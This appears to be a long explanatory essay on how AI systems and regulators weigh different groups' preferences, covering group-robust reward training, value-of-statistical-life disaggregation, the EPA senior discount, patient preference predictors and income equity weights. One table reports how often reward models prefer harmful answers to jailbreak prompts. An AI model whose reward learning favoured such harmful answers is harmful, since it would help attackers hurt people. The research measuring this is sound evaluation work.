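A group's loss is high when the model predicts its choices poorly. At χ = 0, training is ordinary pooled training, and at χ = 1, only the worst-predicted group's loss counts. The paper recommends mixing the two because focusing on the worst group can hurt average performance.

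An invented example shows how much control a small group can get. Group 1 makes 90 per cent of the comparisons and prefers a careful answer to a fast one 95 per cent of the time. Group 2 makes the other 10 per cent and prefers the fast answer, but only by 60 to 40. If developers weight the groups by size, the model learns these probabilities that a person prefers the careful answer:

| χ | Probability of preferring the careful answer |
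|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 50% |

At χ = 1, any two groups that lean in opposite directions end up at 50 per cent, whatever their sizes and however strongly they lean, so a small group with a mild preference cancels out a large group with a strong opposing one.

Developers also measure the preferences of small groups least accurately. Suppose Group 2 prefers the careful answer by 60 to 40, but developers ask only ten of its members. About one time in six, six or more of the ten will choose the fast answer, and the model will learn to accommodate a preference the group doesn't have. If a group is evenly split, no model can predict its choices better than a coin toss, so the loss for that group stays high and training keeps concentrating on it to no purpose. Raters within each group agreed little in the study by Ali and colleagues, so developers should check a group's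 sample size and internal agreement before they set χ much above zero.

### Predicting a range of judgments

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict how much people's scores for an answer vary as well as the average score. In the simpler version, each answer *a* has a mean μ(*a*) and a standard deviation σ(*a*). When someone prefers *a* to *b*, the loss is

−log Φ[(μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²)]

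where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ warns developers that people disagree about an answer, even if the data don't say who the people are.

They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The reward models didn't know which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful:

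| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, judging by the lowest scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a more flexible version of the method, which doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve. The improvement came from judging each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. Predicting the range of scores did not help by itself.

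That rule suits bomb-making instructions, but it gives something close to a veto to any group of more than about 1 per cent. If a small group strongly objects to answers about contraception, the system will avoid giving those answers, however many people need them. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The developer has to pick a percentile, which sets how many people must object before their objection counts.

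A system can also predict each person's judgment separately, but pooled ratings help little with this. In the harm-rating study by Li and colleagues, the average rater's scores reduced GPT-4.1's typical error by only about one point out of 100. The person's own past ratings helped more. A short written summary of the person's values gave less than half the improvement that those past ratings did.

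## When is a separate valuation for each group justified?

A separate valuation for each group is easiest to defend when the group's members pay for their own protection, bear the risk themselves and have different preferences from other people. It is much harder to defend when somebody else pays, or when a group's low valuation comes from poverty or a lack of choices. Two official attempts to value some people's lives less, one in the United States and one in a UN climate report, had this problem and drew protests.

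### The argument for separate values

Sunstein argued for separate values in a 2004 law review article, *Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation*, and revised the argument in 2013. It has three premises:

1. The VSL comes from what people are willing to pay to reduce a risk.
2. Willingness to pay differs between people and between risks.
3. Making people pay more for a protection than it is worth to them leaves them worse off.

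Suppose everyone would pay up to $60 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of cancer from arsenic in tap water, and removing it adds $100 to each person's water bill. Each person loses $40 that they might have spent on food, medical care or reducing a bigger risk. When people would pay different amounts, a uniform VSL imposes the same kind of loss on poorer people who pay for their own protection. Sunstein compares this to making everyone buy a Volvo, which would make poor drivers safer without transferring any money to them. He concludes that agencies should use people's own values as far as the data allow, at least where people pay for their own protection.

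The first premise describes what agencies already do. Sunstein defends it because people usually know their own priorities and because they are entitled to decide how to spend their own money. Anyone who thinks health is good for people whether or not they want it will reject the first reason, and Sunstein accepts that willingness to pay makes little sense on that view. The third premise is more fragile because it holds only if people pay for their own protection and understand the risk.

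The argument also supports going beyond groups to a separate value for each person. A group's average helps only to the extent that its members resemble each other. Whether someone claimed benefits accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of an AI system, so a separate rate for claimants would fit very few of them better than a uniform rate would. Income predicts willingness to pay much better, so the argument gives some support to values that vary by income and little to values that vary by race or sex.

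### By risk or by person?

Sunstein would vary the VSL by type of risk as well as type of person. In his example, people would pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in a car crash and $100 to avoid the same risk of dying of cancer. A regulator who uses $75 for both will require a $70 car safety feature that buyers value at $50, and will reject a $90 cancer protection that they value at $100.

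Values that vary only by risk apply equally to everyone who faces the risk, so they are less likely to insult anyone. The EPA's Science Advisory Board, which Sunstein quotes, expected some audiences to find them more palatable than values that vary by person. (Whether people really would pay more to avoid dying of cancer is disputed.)

But different risks fall on different people. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the average cancer death takes less than 40 per cent as many years of life as the average death in a car crash. If agencies valued deaths by the years lost, the cost per life saved by environmental rules would more than double relative to road safety rules, because environmental rules mostly protect older people. A rate for cancer deaths calculated this way would be close to a rate based on age. Similarly, a benefits agency that sets one rate for wrongly refused disability claims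 and another for housing claims is partly setting a rate for disabled people. That may be justified if wrongly refusing a disability claim does more damage, but the agency would need evidence of this.

### The $9 measure with separate values

With separate values, the $9 safety measure goes ahead only for the richer group, whose members value it at $18 each. It fails for the poorer group, whose members value it at $6. Compared with having no measure at all, the net gain per person is:

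| Who gets the measure | Who pays | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The people it protects | −$3 | +$9 |
| Richer group only | The people it protects | $0 | +$9 |
| Everyone | Outsiders | +$6 | +$18 |
| Richer group only | Outsiders | $0 | +$18 |

Separate values spare the poorer group a loss if people pay for their own protection. If outsiders pay instead, separate values deprive each poorer person of protection worth $6 to them and save the outsiders $9 per person. For every million people in the poorer group, that means one more expected death and $9 million saved.

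A standard cost-benefit analysis would still count this as an improvement, because the outsiders could use the saving to compensate the people who lose out. If they gave each poorer person $7, the poorer group would be $1 a head better off than with the measure, and the outsiders would keep $2. But the analysis doesn't require this payment, and without it the poorer group is worse off.

People pay for some of the protections they receive but don't bear the full cost of others. Sunstein cites evidence that when American states introduced compensation for injured workers, non-union workers' wages fell by almost exactly the expected value of the new benefits, so these workers paid for their own insurance. Water customers likewise pay for cleaner water through their bills. But he also cites evidence that poorer people get a disproportionate share of the benefits of reducing air pollution without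 bearing the full cost.

Many regulations protect a whole town or industry at once, so officials can't tailor them to each group. An AI system that decides one case at a time can usually tailor its decisions, which makes separate valuations practical. Before choosing them, its operator has to find out who bears the cost.

### Taste and need

Some people mind a risk less than others do. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a study that inferred a VSL of $2.9 million from how often motorcyclists wear helmets, compared with $3.8 million to $17.2 million from how often people wear seat belts. To the extent that the gap reflects how much riders enjoy riding, a regulator deciding whether to require new motorcycle equipment has good reason to use the riders' own figure, since they pay for the equipment and take the risk.

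The same figure would be a bad guide for the software in a car. It measures how much riders would give up for their own safety, but they give up nothing when a car brakes to avoid them. A driver-assistance system that braked later for motorcyclists because of their low VSL would expose them to more danger from other people, which their own willingness to take risks does not justify.

Differences in exposure often don't need a separate rate. If the $9 measure cut one group's risk by three in a million instead of one in a million, the reduction would be worth $36 a person at the pooled VSL of $12 million. The group would get more protection because the measure reduced its risk more, whether or not its members valued risk reduction differently from other people.

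Differences in need are a harder case, because the same event can harm some people more than others. A wrongful refusal may mean an unpleasant month for a family with savings but the loss of a home for a family without them, and a system can reasonably give the two different weights. It should use data on savings directly if it can, because a demographic label is a poor substitute.

### Poverty and discrimination

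Sunstein imagines people so poor that they would pay only $1 each to remove a 1-in-20 yearly risk of dying from polluted water. Dividing the payment by the risk gives a VSL of $20. If removing the risk costs $2 a person, the cleanup fails a cost-benefit test based on their willingness to pay, but that is not a reason to leave the water polluted.

His distinction between forced purchases and subsidies applies here too. A government should not make these people spend more on clean water than they want to, but he points out that nobody would require poor people to be willing to pay $100 for a $100 cheque before giving it to them. When poverty lowers people's willingness to pay, it therefore limits what a system may charge them, but not what others may spend on them. A shopping assistant should stay within its user's budget, but a housing authority's repair-scheduling system should not delay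 a visit to a gas leak because the tenants would pay less to have it fixed.

Sunstein's argument also doesn't depend on the distribution of income being fair. If people would pay $60 now but $120 with twice the wealth, charging them $120 today doesn't correct the injustice, and it takes money from the people who suffered it.

Discrimination in the labour market lowers a group's VSL in two ways. First, it lowers the group's income, which reduces what its members can pay for safety, so the conclusions about poverty apply. Second, it gives the group worse pay for the same danger, so a VSL inferred from wages partly measures what employers offer. That makes the figure unsuitable, whoever pays for the protection. Asking members of the group what they would pay for safety, or adjusting a general VSL for their incomes, would at least avoid this second problem.

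### Adaptation to bad conditions

People may also want less because they have got used to having less. The philosopher Jon Elster studied such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes*, named after Aesop's fable about a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sunstein describes a related process in which people who can't avoid a danger persuade themselves that it is smaller than it is, because believing otherwise is unpleasant. He also describes women who face harassment, believe that little can be done about it, and adapt, citing the philosopher Serene Khader.

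In these cases, people's low willingness to pay is weak evidence of what would improve their lives. Sunstein accepts this but thinks it matters little in ordinary regulation, because he sees no sign that people's views on a 1-in-100,000 risk have often adapted in this way. He may be right about arsenic in tap water, which most people rarely think about. His argument is less convincing for a benefits system, because many claimants have long experience of waiting and being refused.

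In the survey by Dong and colleagues, claimants in the experiment with pairs of AI systems gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. That difference alone doesn't show whether an agency should value speed less for claimants, because two explanations would produce the same numbers. Claimants may have resigned themselves to waiting, in which case the agency shouldn't use their answer as a reason to keep them waiting. Or they may have learned how to get through a wait, in which case they know something that other people don't and the agency should listen to them.

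An agency could learn more by paying some claimants sooner for a year and then asking them again. If they then placed a much higher value on speed, adaptation would be a plausible explanation. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because people also get used to good things and dislike losing them.

Simple mistakes about risk raise a milder form of the same problem. Officials who correct for these mistakes may assume a group is mistaken whenever it disagrees with their own view, so they should have evidence that better-informed members of the group would choose differently.

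### Preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, about other people's lives, and argued that governments should not simply add external preferences to the total. Suppose two patients want the last hospital bed equally badly, and five onlookers want the first to have it because they dislike the second's ethnic group. If the hospital counts everyone's preferences equally, the second patient loses the bed because of the onlookers' prejudice.

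Sunstein makes a similar point about willingness to pay. Harassers might be willing to pay more to go on harassing than their victims could pay to stop them, but the law forbids harassment anyway, partly to change what people want.

Altruistic preferences are harder to deal with. Sunstein wants regulators to count what friends and relatives would pay for a person's safety. If John would pay $25 to remove a risk to himself and his wife Jane would pay another $25 to protect him, the protection is worth $50 to the couple. The same protection for a man with no family would be worth only $25. Dworkin's objection applies here too, because people would get more protection if others loved them.

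This matters for AI because much of the available data, including answers to the Moral Machine and the kidney surveys, consists of external preferences. A group-specific rate drawn from such answers would reflect how one group thinks others should be treated. That is a much weaker reason for using the rate than the group's wishes about its own risks.

### The "senior death discount"

In the early 2000s the EPA analysed several proposed rules twice, once with its usual value of a statistical life and once with a lower one for older people. For Clear Skies, a plan to reduce air pollution, the second analysis valued people over 70 at $2.3 million and younger people at $3.7 million, according to Reason's *cost of living* (2003). Kniesner and Viscusi put the cutoff at 65 and note that the older group made up 76 per cent of the deaths the plan would prevent, so a 37 per cent discount would have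 cut the total value of the lives saved by about 28 per cent.

Opponents called the EPA's lower valuation of older people's lives the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* described demonstrators wearing stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off". On May 7, 2003, EPA head Christine Todd Whitman announced that the agency would no longer use the discount, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*. The White House budget office also dropped it, and the EPA's *Public Listening Sessions* quotes the office's explanation that the evidence on how the value of a statistical life changes with age was mixed. The EPA returned to one value for adults of all ages.

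Such criticism was partly deserved, although the EPA's science advisers later blamed it on poor communication, saying that people had confused what a group would pay for safety with the worth of its members. The discount came from a survey in Britain, where incomes and health insurance differ from those in the United States, and some of the survey's estimates showed no significant effect of age. Older people would also have got most of the protection without paying the whole cost, so their willingness to pay was not the obvious measure. A better argument for a discount is that older people have fewer years to lose, but a flat discount reflects this badly because it treats a 71-year-old and a 95-year-old alike.

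A discount for age returned in a less visible form in 2023, when the EPA estimated the damage done by greenhouse gases, including deaths. Kniesner and Viscusi explain that the EPA divided an average VSL of about $12.6 million by the 38.6 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives about $326,000 a year, and then multiplied this by each person's remaining years. A person's VSL therefore falls from $24.8 million at birth to $4.8 million at 70 and $2.8 million at 80. The VSL at 70 is about 62 per cent lower than at 40, a far larger discount than the one that caused the protests in 2003. The discount also doesn't match people's behaviour, since the VSL estimated from wage data is $9.4 million at age 62.

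### A life in a poor country

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had a similar dispute in 1995. Economists drafting a chapter of its second major report valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, according to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995). The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth reported that the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru objected at a meeting in Geneva that July. Aubrey Meyer, who ran the campaign group Global Commons Institute, told The Independent that using such low values seemed to endorse "the economics of genocide".

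The Global Commons Institute's more precise objection was that developing countries had not caused climate change. Willingness to pay measures what the victims would give up to avoid a harm that mostly richer people had inflicted on them. One could equally ask how much compensation the victims would demand to accept it, and their incomes wouldn't limit the answer in the same way.

In the IPCC's next major report, *The Use of Average Damages* notes that many analysts think it unacceptable to use different values in a policy that the whole world has to agree on, so they apply one average VSL to every country. One estimate put that average at about $1 million, which is roughly ten times the 1995 figure for people in poorer countries and a third less than the figure for people in the richest. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, using the average has the same effect as giving each dollar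 of a poorer person's willingness to pay a proportionately larger weight. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeated the recommendation as a way to treat all human beings as equal.

The IPCC did not extend this to every decision a country makes, and said that national perspectives needed separate treatment. If a poor country spends its own taxpayers' money on crash barriers, a VSL of $1 million could lead it to buy barriers that its people value less than schools or clinics. A lower national figure can then be in their interest, even though using that figure to decide how much rich countries should pollute would wrong them.

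### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Group data are most tempting when nobody can ask the person concerned. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted doctors to keep her alive. In such cases, doctors usually ask the family to decide as the patient would have.

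Families often guess wrongly which treatments an incapacitated patient would want, and many find the responsibility very stressful. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how researchers test these guesses. They ask patients who can still make their own decisions which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, and separately ask a relative to predict each patient's answers. One review collected 16 such studies, with 19,526 pairs of answers.

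The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using surveys to predict a patient's wishes from traits such as age and sex. This is a much better use of group data than valuing a safety measure by people's income, because the aim is to give the patient what they would have chosen. Critics object that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient if it relied on what similar people want and ignored the patient's own reasons. That objection has some force, but if the family doesn't know the patient's reasons either, it is unlikely to choose better by ignoring the survey evidence.

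More recent proposals use personal data to try to answer the critics. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a language model trained further on material written by or about the patient. They have not finished a prototype, but they cite a related one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to train several models, the simplest on demographic data. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, which Earp and colleagues say is about equal to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Two of the prototype's developers had earlier doubted that language models could predict patients' preferences.

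However, an accuracy figure needs a baseline. If 65 per cent of people would refuse a treatment, guessing "refuse" for everybody is right 65 per cent of the time, without any knowledge of the patient. Nobody can check a prediction about a real patient, even by asking them after they recover, because they may have changed their mind.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised model can't escape the problem it was meant to solve. If the patient's messages include a clear statement about life support, the family should read it themselves and see when it was written and whether it was a joke. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people. It might link ordering Chinese food and watching horror films to refusing life support, and present the result in the patient's style. Marchegiani would have AI search the messages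 and show relevant passages word for word, leaving the family and doctors to interpret them.

Searching first is sensible, but the argument leaves out indirect evidence about the person. In the kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues fitted simple models to 20 of a person's choices. The most accurate model predicted the same person's other choices 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when people could also choose a coin flip. The 20 choices were only indirect evidence about the others, although some of the accuracy may come from cases on which nearly everyone agrees. Language models did little or no better with the same 20 choices than without them, which is a reason for caution about the kind of system that Earp and colleagues want to build.

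Relatives are open to patient preference predictors but want to stay in charge of their use. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using predictors. Some feared that hospitals would use the predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minority groups. The first fear is reasonable, since a hospital can save money when a model predicts that people like this patient would refuse treatment. Earp and colleagues discuss having a model draft a person's treatment instructions while the person is still well and can correct them, which would avoid much of the problem.

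### How group rates go wrong

Even a well-justified group rate will be wrong for many of the people it covers. Suppose one third of the poorer group would pay $12 for the $9 safety measure and the rest only $3, for an average of $6, while one third of the richer group would pay $6 and the rest $24, for an average of $18. Separate group rates deny the measure to the third of the poorer group who would buy it and impose it on the third of the richer group who wouldn't. If everyone pays for their own protection, the average gain per person is $3 when everyone has to buy the measure, $4.50 when only the richer group does, and $5.50 when each person chooses, so individual choice is better than a group rate when the operator can ask people what they want.

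A system can also put people in the wrong group, especially if it guesses from emails or a postcode. If it misclassifies one person in ten from each group, the gain from separate rates falls from $4.50 to $3.90. If it misclassifies one in four, the gain falls to $3, the same as from giving everyone the measure. These averages don't show who is harmed by the errors. A richer person misclassified as poor loses protection worth $9 more than it costs, and may never find out why.

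Small samples make group-specific rates unreliable. If ratings vary as much as they did in the British survey of claimants, an agency would need answers from about 800 people in a group to estimate its average rating to within 2 points. Dividing the population by sex, ethnicity (four groups) and income (three bands) makes 24 groups, so the survey would need about 19,000 people. An agency that sets separate rates from a smaller survey will treat groups differently partly because of who happened to answer.

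Finally, a valuation that is too low can produce data that seems to confirm it. Suppose an AI insurance agent estimates that a group values some extra cover at $6 a month, and shows its members only plans that cost $6 or less. They might be willing to pay $10, but their purchases won't show it. If some choose cheaper plans and the average price paid falls to $5, a new version trained on those purchases may lower the limit to $5. The developer can prevent this by showing the full range of plans to a random sample of each group and estimating demand only from their choices.

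## How do equity weights work, and when do they backfire?

The basic case for equity weights is that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a wealthy one, as McKenney explains in *Updating Circular A-4*. The weights work as intended when the analyst starts from what each group's gains and losses are worth to that group. They can backfire when the analyst combines them with a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL), because a measure that makes poorer people worse off can then look like a large benefit to them.

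### The formula in Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives to US federal agencies. In November 2023 OMB issued a new version that let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. The formula was:

weight = (group's median income ÷ US median income)^(−1.4)

A household on the median income has a weight of 1. The second column below shows the weights the formula gives for a median of $75,000, roughly the figure for 2022. The other columns show how much the weights change with the exponent.

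| Household income | Exponent −1.4 | Exponent −1.0 | Exponent −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| $50,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| $100,000 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| $1 million | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

With OMB's exponent, a dollar lost by a household with an income of $25,000 counts as much as $18 lost by a household with an income of $200,000, or $175 lost by one with an income of $1 million.

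Agencies did not have to use the weights. According to Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, an agency that used them still had to publish unweighted totals but could choose another exponent if it suited the regulation better. The agency could treat the weighted total as its main estimate unless the unweighted total was more informative about people's welfare.

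### Where the exponent comes from

The 1.4 is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by one per cent. Doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them at an elasticity of 1.0, and cuts it by about 62 per cent at 1.4.

The formula follows from a simple model in which social welfare is the sum of everyone's well-being, everyone gets the same well-being from a given income, and the elasticity, ε, is the same at every income. An extra dollar is then worth *y*^(−ε) to someone with income *y*. Dividing this by what a dollar is worth to someone with the median income gives the weight.

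The second assumption is the hardest to test. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi points out that economists can estimate a person's well-being only up to an unknown scale. Someone's choices can show how quickly money loses its value to them as they get richer, but not whether a dollar matters more to them than to somebody else. This is a fair objection to calling the weights a measurement. But adding up unweighted dollars has the same problem if the total is supposed to measure welfare, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to a millionaire as to a cleaner. Assuming that people are roughly alike seems more reasonable.

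Estimates of the elasticity also vary. OMB said that 1.4 reflected the most up-to-date survey of the research. The economists Acland and Greenberg, whose approach is closest to OMB's, had reviewed earlier estimates and arrived at 1.6, but OMB did not use that result because their review included 75 duplicates. Hemel cites studies of working behaviour and self-reported well-being that suggest about 1.0.

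The choice of elasticity matters most when incomes are furthest apart. Hemel imagines a regulation that gives one average American $1 and costs the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos $90,000. If Bezos has 100,000 times the average income, the regulation narrowly passes a weighted test at an elasticity of 1.0. At 1.4, it would pass even if it cost him nearly $10 million.

### The $9 measure with weights

Take the $9 safety measure again, with the people it protects paying for it and one decision covering both groups. With $80,000 as the reference income, the poorer group's weight is (40,000 ÷ 80,000)^(−1.4), or 2.64, and the richer group's is 0.57. The last column adds up the results for one person from each group:

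| | Poorer group | Richer group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain with separate VSLs | −$3 | +$9 | +$6 |
| The same, weighted | −7.9 | +5.1 | −2.8 |
| Net gain with a uniform VSL | +$3 | +$3 | +$6 |
| The same, weighted | +7.9 | +1.7 | +9.6 |

Without weights, the measure passes under either approach. With weights and separate VSLs, it fails, because the poorer person's $3 loss outweighs the richer person's $9 gain. With weights and a uniform VSL, it passes easily, although each member of the poorer group still pays $9 for something worth $6 to them.

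The choice of reference income doesn't affect these verdicts, since changing it multiplies both weights by the same number. The exponent does affect them:

| Elasticity of marginal utility | Weighted total, separate VSLs | Weighted total, uniform VSL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | +3.1 | +6.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | +8.0 |
| 1.4 | −2.8 | +9.6 |
| 1.6 | −4.4 | +10.7 |

A higher elasticity weakens the case for the measure when each group has its own VSL, but strengthens it when the VSL is uniform. Among analysts who use a uniform VSL, those who care more about the poor will therefore recommend the measure more strongly, even though it harms the poor.

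Hemel objects to combining equity weights with equal VSLs because the combination can push officials towards regulations that poorer people would sensibly turn down, as could happen with a rule like the one on rear-view cameras. He allows that there might be a paternalistic case for the combination if poorer people irrationally undervalued their own safety.

### Counting income twice

Combining equity weights with a uniform VSL goes wrong because the uniform VSL already contains weights. In the example, these are 2 for the poorer group and two thirds for the richer one, ratios that Kniesner and Viscusi call a subsidy and a deficit. The formula gives exactly these weights when the exponent is −1.0.

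Farrow, in *When All Lives Matter Equally*, shows that this holds generally. Suppose the VSL rises with income at an elasticity of *e*. Then a person's own VSL is

base VSL × (income ÷ base income)^*e*

and the only way to get the same VSL for everybody is to multiply this by (income ÷ base income)^(−*e*). An agency that uses a uniform VSL has therefore chosen an equity weight, whether or not it meant to. With an elasticity of 0.5 and older data on American incomes, Farrow calculates that the weight is 2.1 for the poorest fifth of households and 0.5 for the richest fifth.

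If the agency then applies the formula from Circular A-4, it weights the benefit a second time. The poorer person's benefit gets a weight of 2 × 2.64, or 5.28, while the $9 they pay gets a weight of 2.64. The analysis therefore values their safety, relative to money, at twice what it is worth to them.

Even without explicit weights, a uniform VSL implicitly weights benefits but not costs. If the agency also applied the implied weights to costs (2 for the poorer person and 2/3 for the richer), the poorer person's $9 would count as $18 and the richer person's $9 as $6. Weighted costs would total $24, the same as the benefits, so the measure would only break even.

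Farrow suggests that analysts could apply the implied weights to other costs and benefits, at least as a check on an unweighted analysis. He thinks the weights might reflect a clear social value, because agencies have used a single VSL for so long. That may read too much into the practice, since an agency can use a single figure for simplicity, or to avoid the offence that separate figures would cause, without believing that a dollar on a poor household's electricity bill should count double.

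### Do the two elasticities cancel out?

To prevent double counting, OMB told agencies in the final version of Circular A-4 not to apply income weights to reductions in the risk of death that they had valued with a uniform VSL. Agencies could still weight other costs and benefits. Under this rule, each person's safety in the example would count as 12, and the weighted costs would be 23.8 for the poorer person and 5.1 for the richer one. The net benefit would be about −4.9, so the measure would fail, as it does with weights and separate VSLs.

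The totals differ, however (−4.9 against −2.8). They would match only if the VSL rose with income at the same rate as the value of a dollar fell, as OMB assumed. Viscusi replies that the evidence doesn't support this assumption. He and Masterman estimate the income elasticity of the American VSL at 0.5 to 0.7, about half or less of the 1.4 OMB used.

If the elasticities differ, consistent weighting gives people's safety different values. Suppose the VSL is $12 million for someone on $80,000. These are the weighted values of cutting each person's risk of death by one in a million:

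| Income elasticity of the VSL | Poorer person | Richer person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20.9 | 8.7 |
| 1.0 | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| 1.4 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Viscusi believes OMB assumed that the two elasticities were equal so that it would not have to value the lives of people with above-average incomes less than other people's.

The size of the gap in the first row suggests a problem with the estimates themselves. Hemel cites an argument by the economist Louis Kaplow that the VSL should rise with income faster than the worth of a dollar falls. In a simple model, someone who survives with probability *p* and gets no value from money after death has a VSL of

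*u*(*y*) ÷ (*p* × *u*′(*y*))

where *u*(*y*) is their well-being if they live and *u*′(*y*) is the worth of an extra dollar. When income rises by one per cent, the worth of a dollar falls by ε per cent, which raises the VSL by about that much. Well-being also rises, because being alive is more pleasant with more money, and this raises the VSL further. An elasticity of 1.4 for the worth of a dollar therefore implies an elasticity above 1.4 for the VSL. American wage studies find half that or less, so either OMB's figure is too high or workers' choices don't fit the model. Both are plausible, given how few choices some workers have. An analyst who combines the two estimates without resolving the conflict will get results that are hard to interpret.

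### When would poorer people prefer a uniform VSL?

A uniform VSL combined with weights doesn't always hurt the poorer group. In *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, Hahn and Muller (2023) compare an average VSL with income-specific ones for public goods such as clean air, which everyone in an area shares. They find that which one a poorer group prefers depends heavily on how much of the cost it bears.

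The $9 measure costs $18 for one person from each group, and the poorer person pays half. By their own valuation, they would come out ahead only if they paid less than a third. Now suppose a different measure gives the same protection but costs $40 for the two people, of which the poorer person pays $4 and the richer person $36:

| | Poorer person | Richer person | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
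| Net gain with separate VSLs | +$2 | −$18 | −4.9 |
| Net gain with a uniform VSL | +$8 | −$24 | +7.5 |

The agency rejects the measure if it uses separate VSLs but approves it if it uses a uniform VSL. The poorer person would prefer the uniform VSL, even though it overstates their gain, because they would then pay $4 for protection worth $6 to them.

Hahn and Muller argue that campaigns for environmental equality often focus on who breathes the dirtiest air, but that once weights differ between groups, the total benefit to society also depends on how costs are shared.

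### Very low incomes

The formula's weight also approaches infinity as income approaches zero. With a median of $75,000, a household with an income of $750 gets a weight of about 631, and one with an income of $75 gets about 15,800. Some of these households are destitute, but others may be students with support from their parents, or business owners who had a bad year.

Hahn and Muller call the result a "dictator paradox", because a few people with almost no income can decide the outcome for everyone. They tested this on a proposal to tighten the US limit on fine airborne particles from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. When they weighted each household by its own income, 66 per cent of the estimated net benefits went to the poorest 0.01 per cent of households.

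Grouping households reduces the problem, but the choice of groups affects the answer. Suppose two households have incomes of $10,000 and $70,000. With $80,000 as the reference, their weights are 18.4 and 1.2, which average 9.8. If an analyst averages the incomes before applying the formula, both households get a weight of 2.6. When Hahn and Muller used weights and income-specific VSLs in the air pollution study, the level of grouping could turn a net benefit into a net cost. They say there is no theoretical guidance on how to choose the groups.

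In its 2024 guidance, the Federal Emergency Management Agency instead treated every household below the 5th percentile of income as if it were at the 5th percentile. This prevents a few very poor households from dominating the result, but the weights no longer distinguish a household at the 5th percentile from one with no income.

An AI system that looks up or guesses each person's income is especially prone to this problem. If it misreads an income of $40,000 as $4,000, the person's weight rises 25-fold, and if it misreads it as $400,000, the weight falls to one twenty-fifth. A developer who uses weights therefore needs to set upper and lower limits on them, and should check whether a few cases account for most of the weighted total.

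### What governments use now

The US weights are no longer in force. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of 31 January, required OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 one. OMB did so on 12 February, and its list of memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no later change to the circular. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), issued by OMB's director, also revoked the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes, which contained the same weights.

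The weights barely had time to affect regulation. Febrizio and colleagues note that the 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. American agencies can still report who gains and loses from a regulation because the 2003 version allows it, according to Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines correctly focuses on accounting for inequality in regulations*. Viscusi opposed the weights but wants agencies to report results for a standard set of income groups, so that officials can see the effects and decide how much they matter.

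Britain has accepted weights for longer. The 2003 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies, said that in principle analysts should weight every cost and benefit by the relative prosperity of the people affected, in a passage quoted by Hahn and Muller. The 2020 edition still allowed weights and used an elasticity of 1.3, according to Hemel. In the two-group example with separate VSLs, that elasticity gives a total of about −2.1, so the measure would fail there too. The World Bank adopted weights for its projects in 1980 but applied them inconsistently.

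Health services can weight health gains instead of money. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. In 2022 it began multiplying the health gains of some severely ill patients by 1.2 or 1.7. These weights depend on how much healthy life a patient stands to lose, not on income. They also avoid the double counting that a uniform VSL can cause, because nobody has to convert the health gain into dollars before weighting it.

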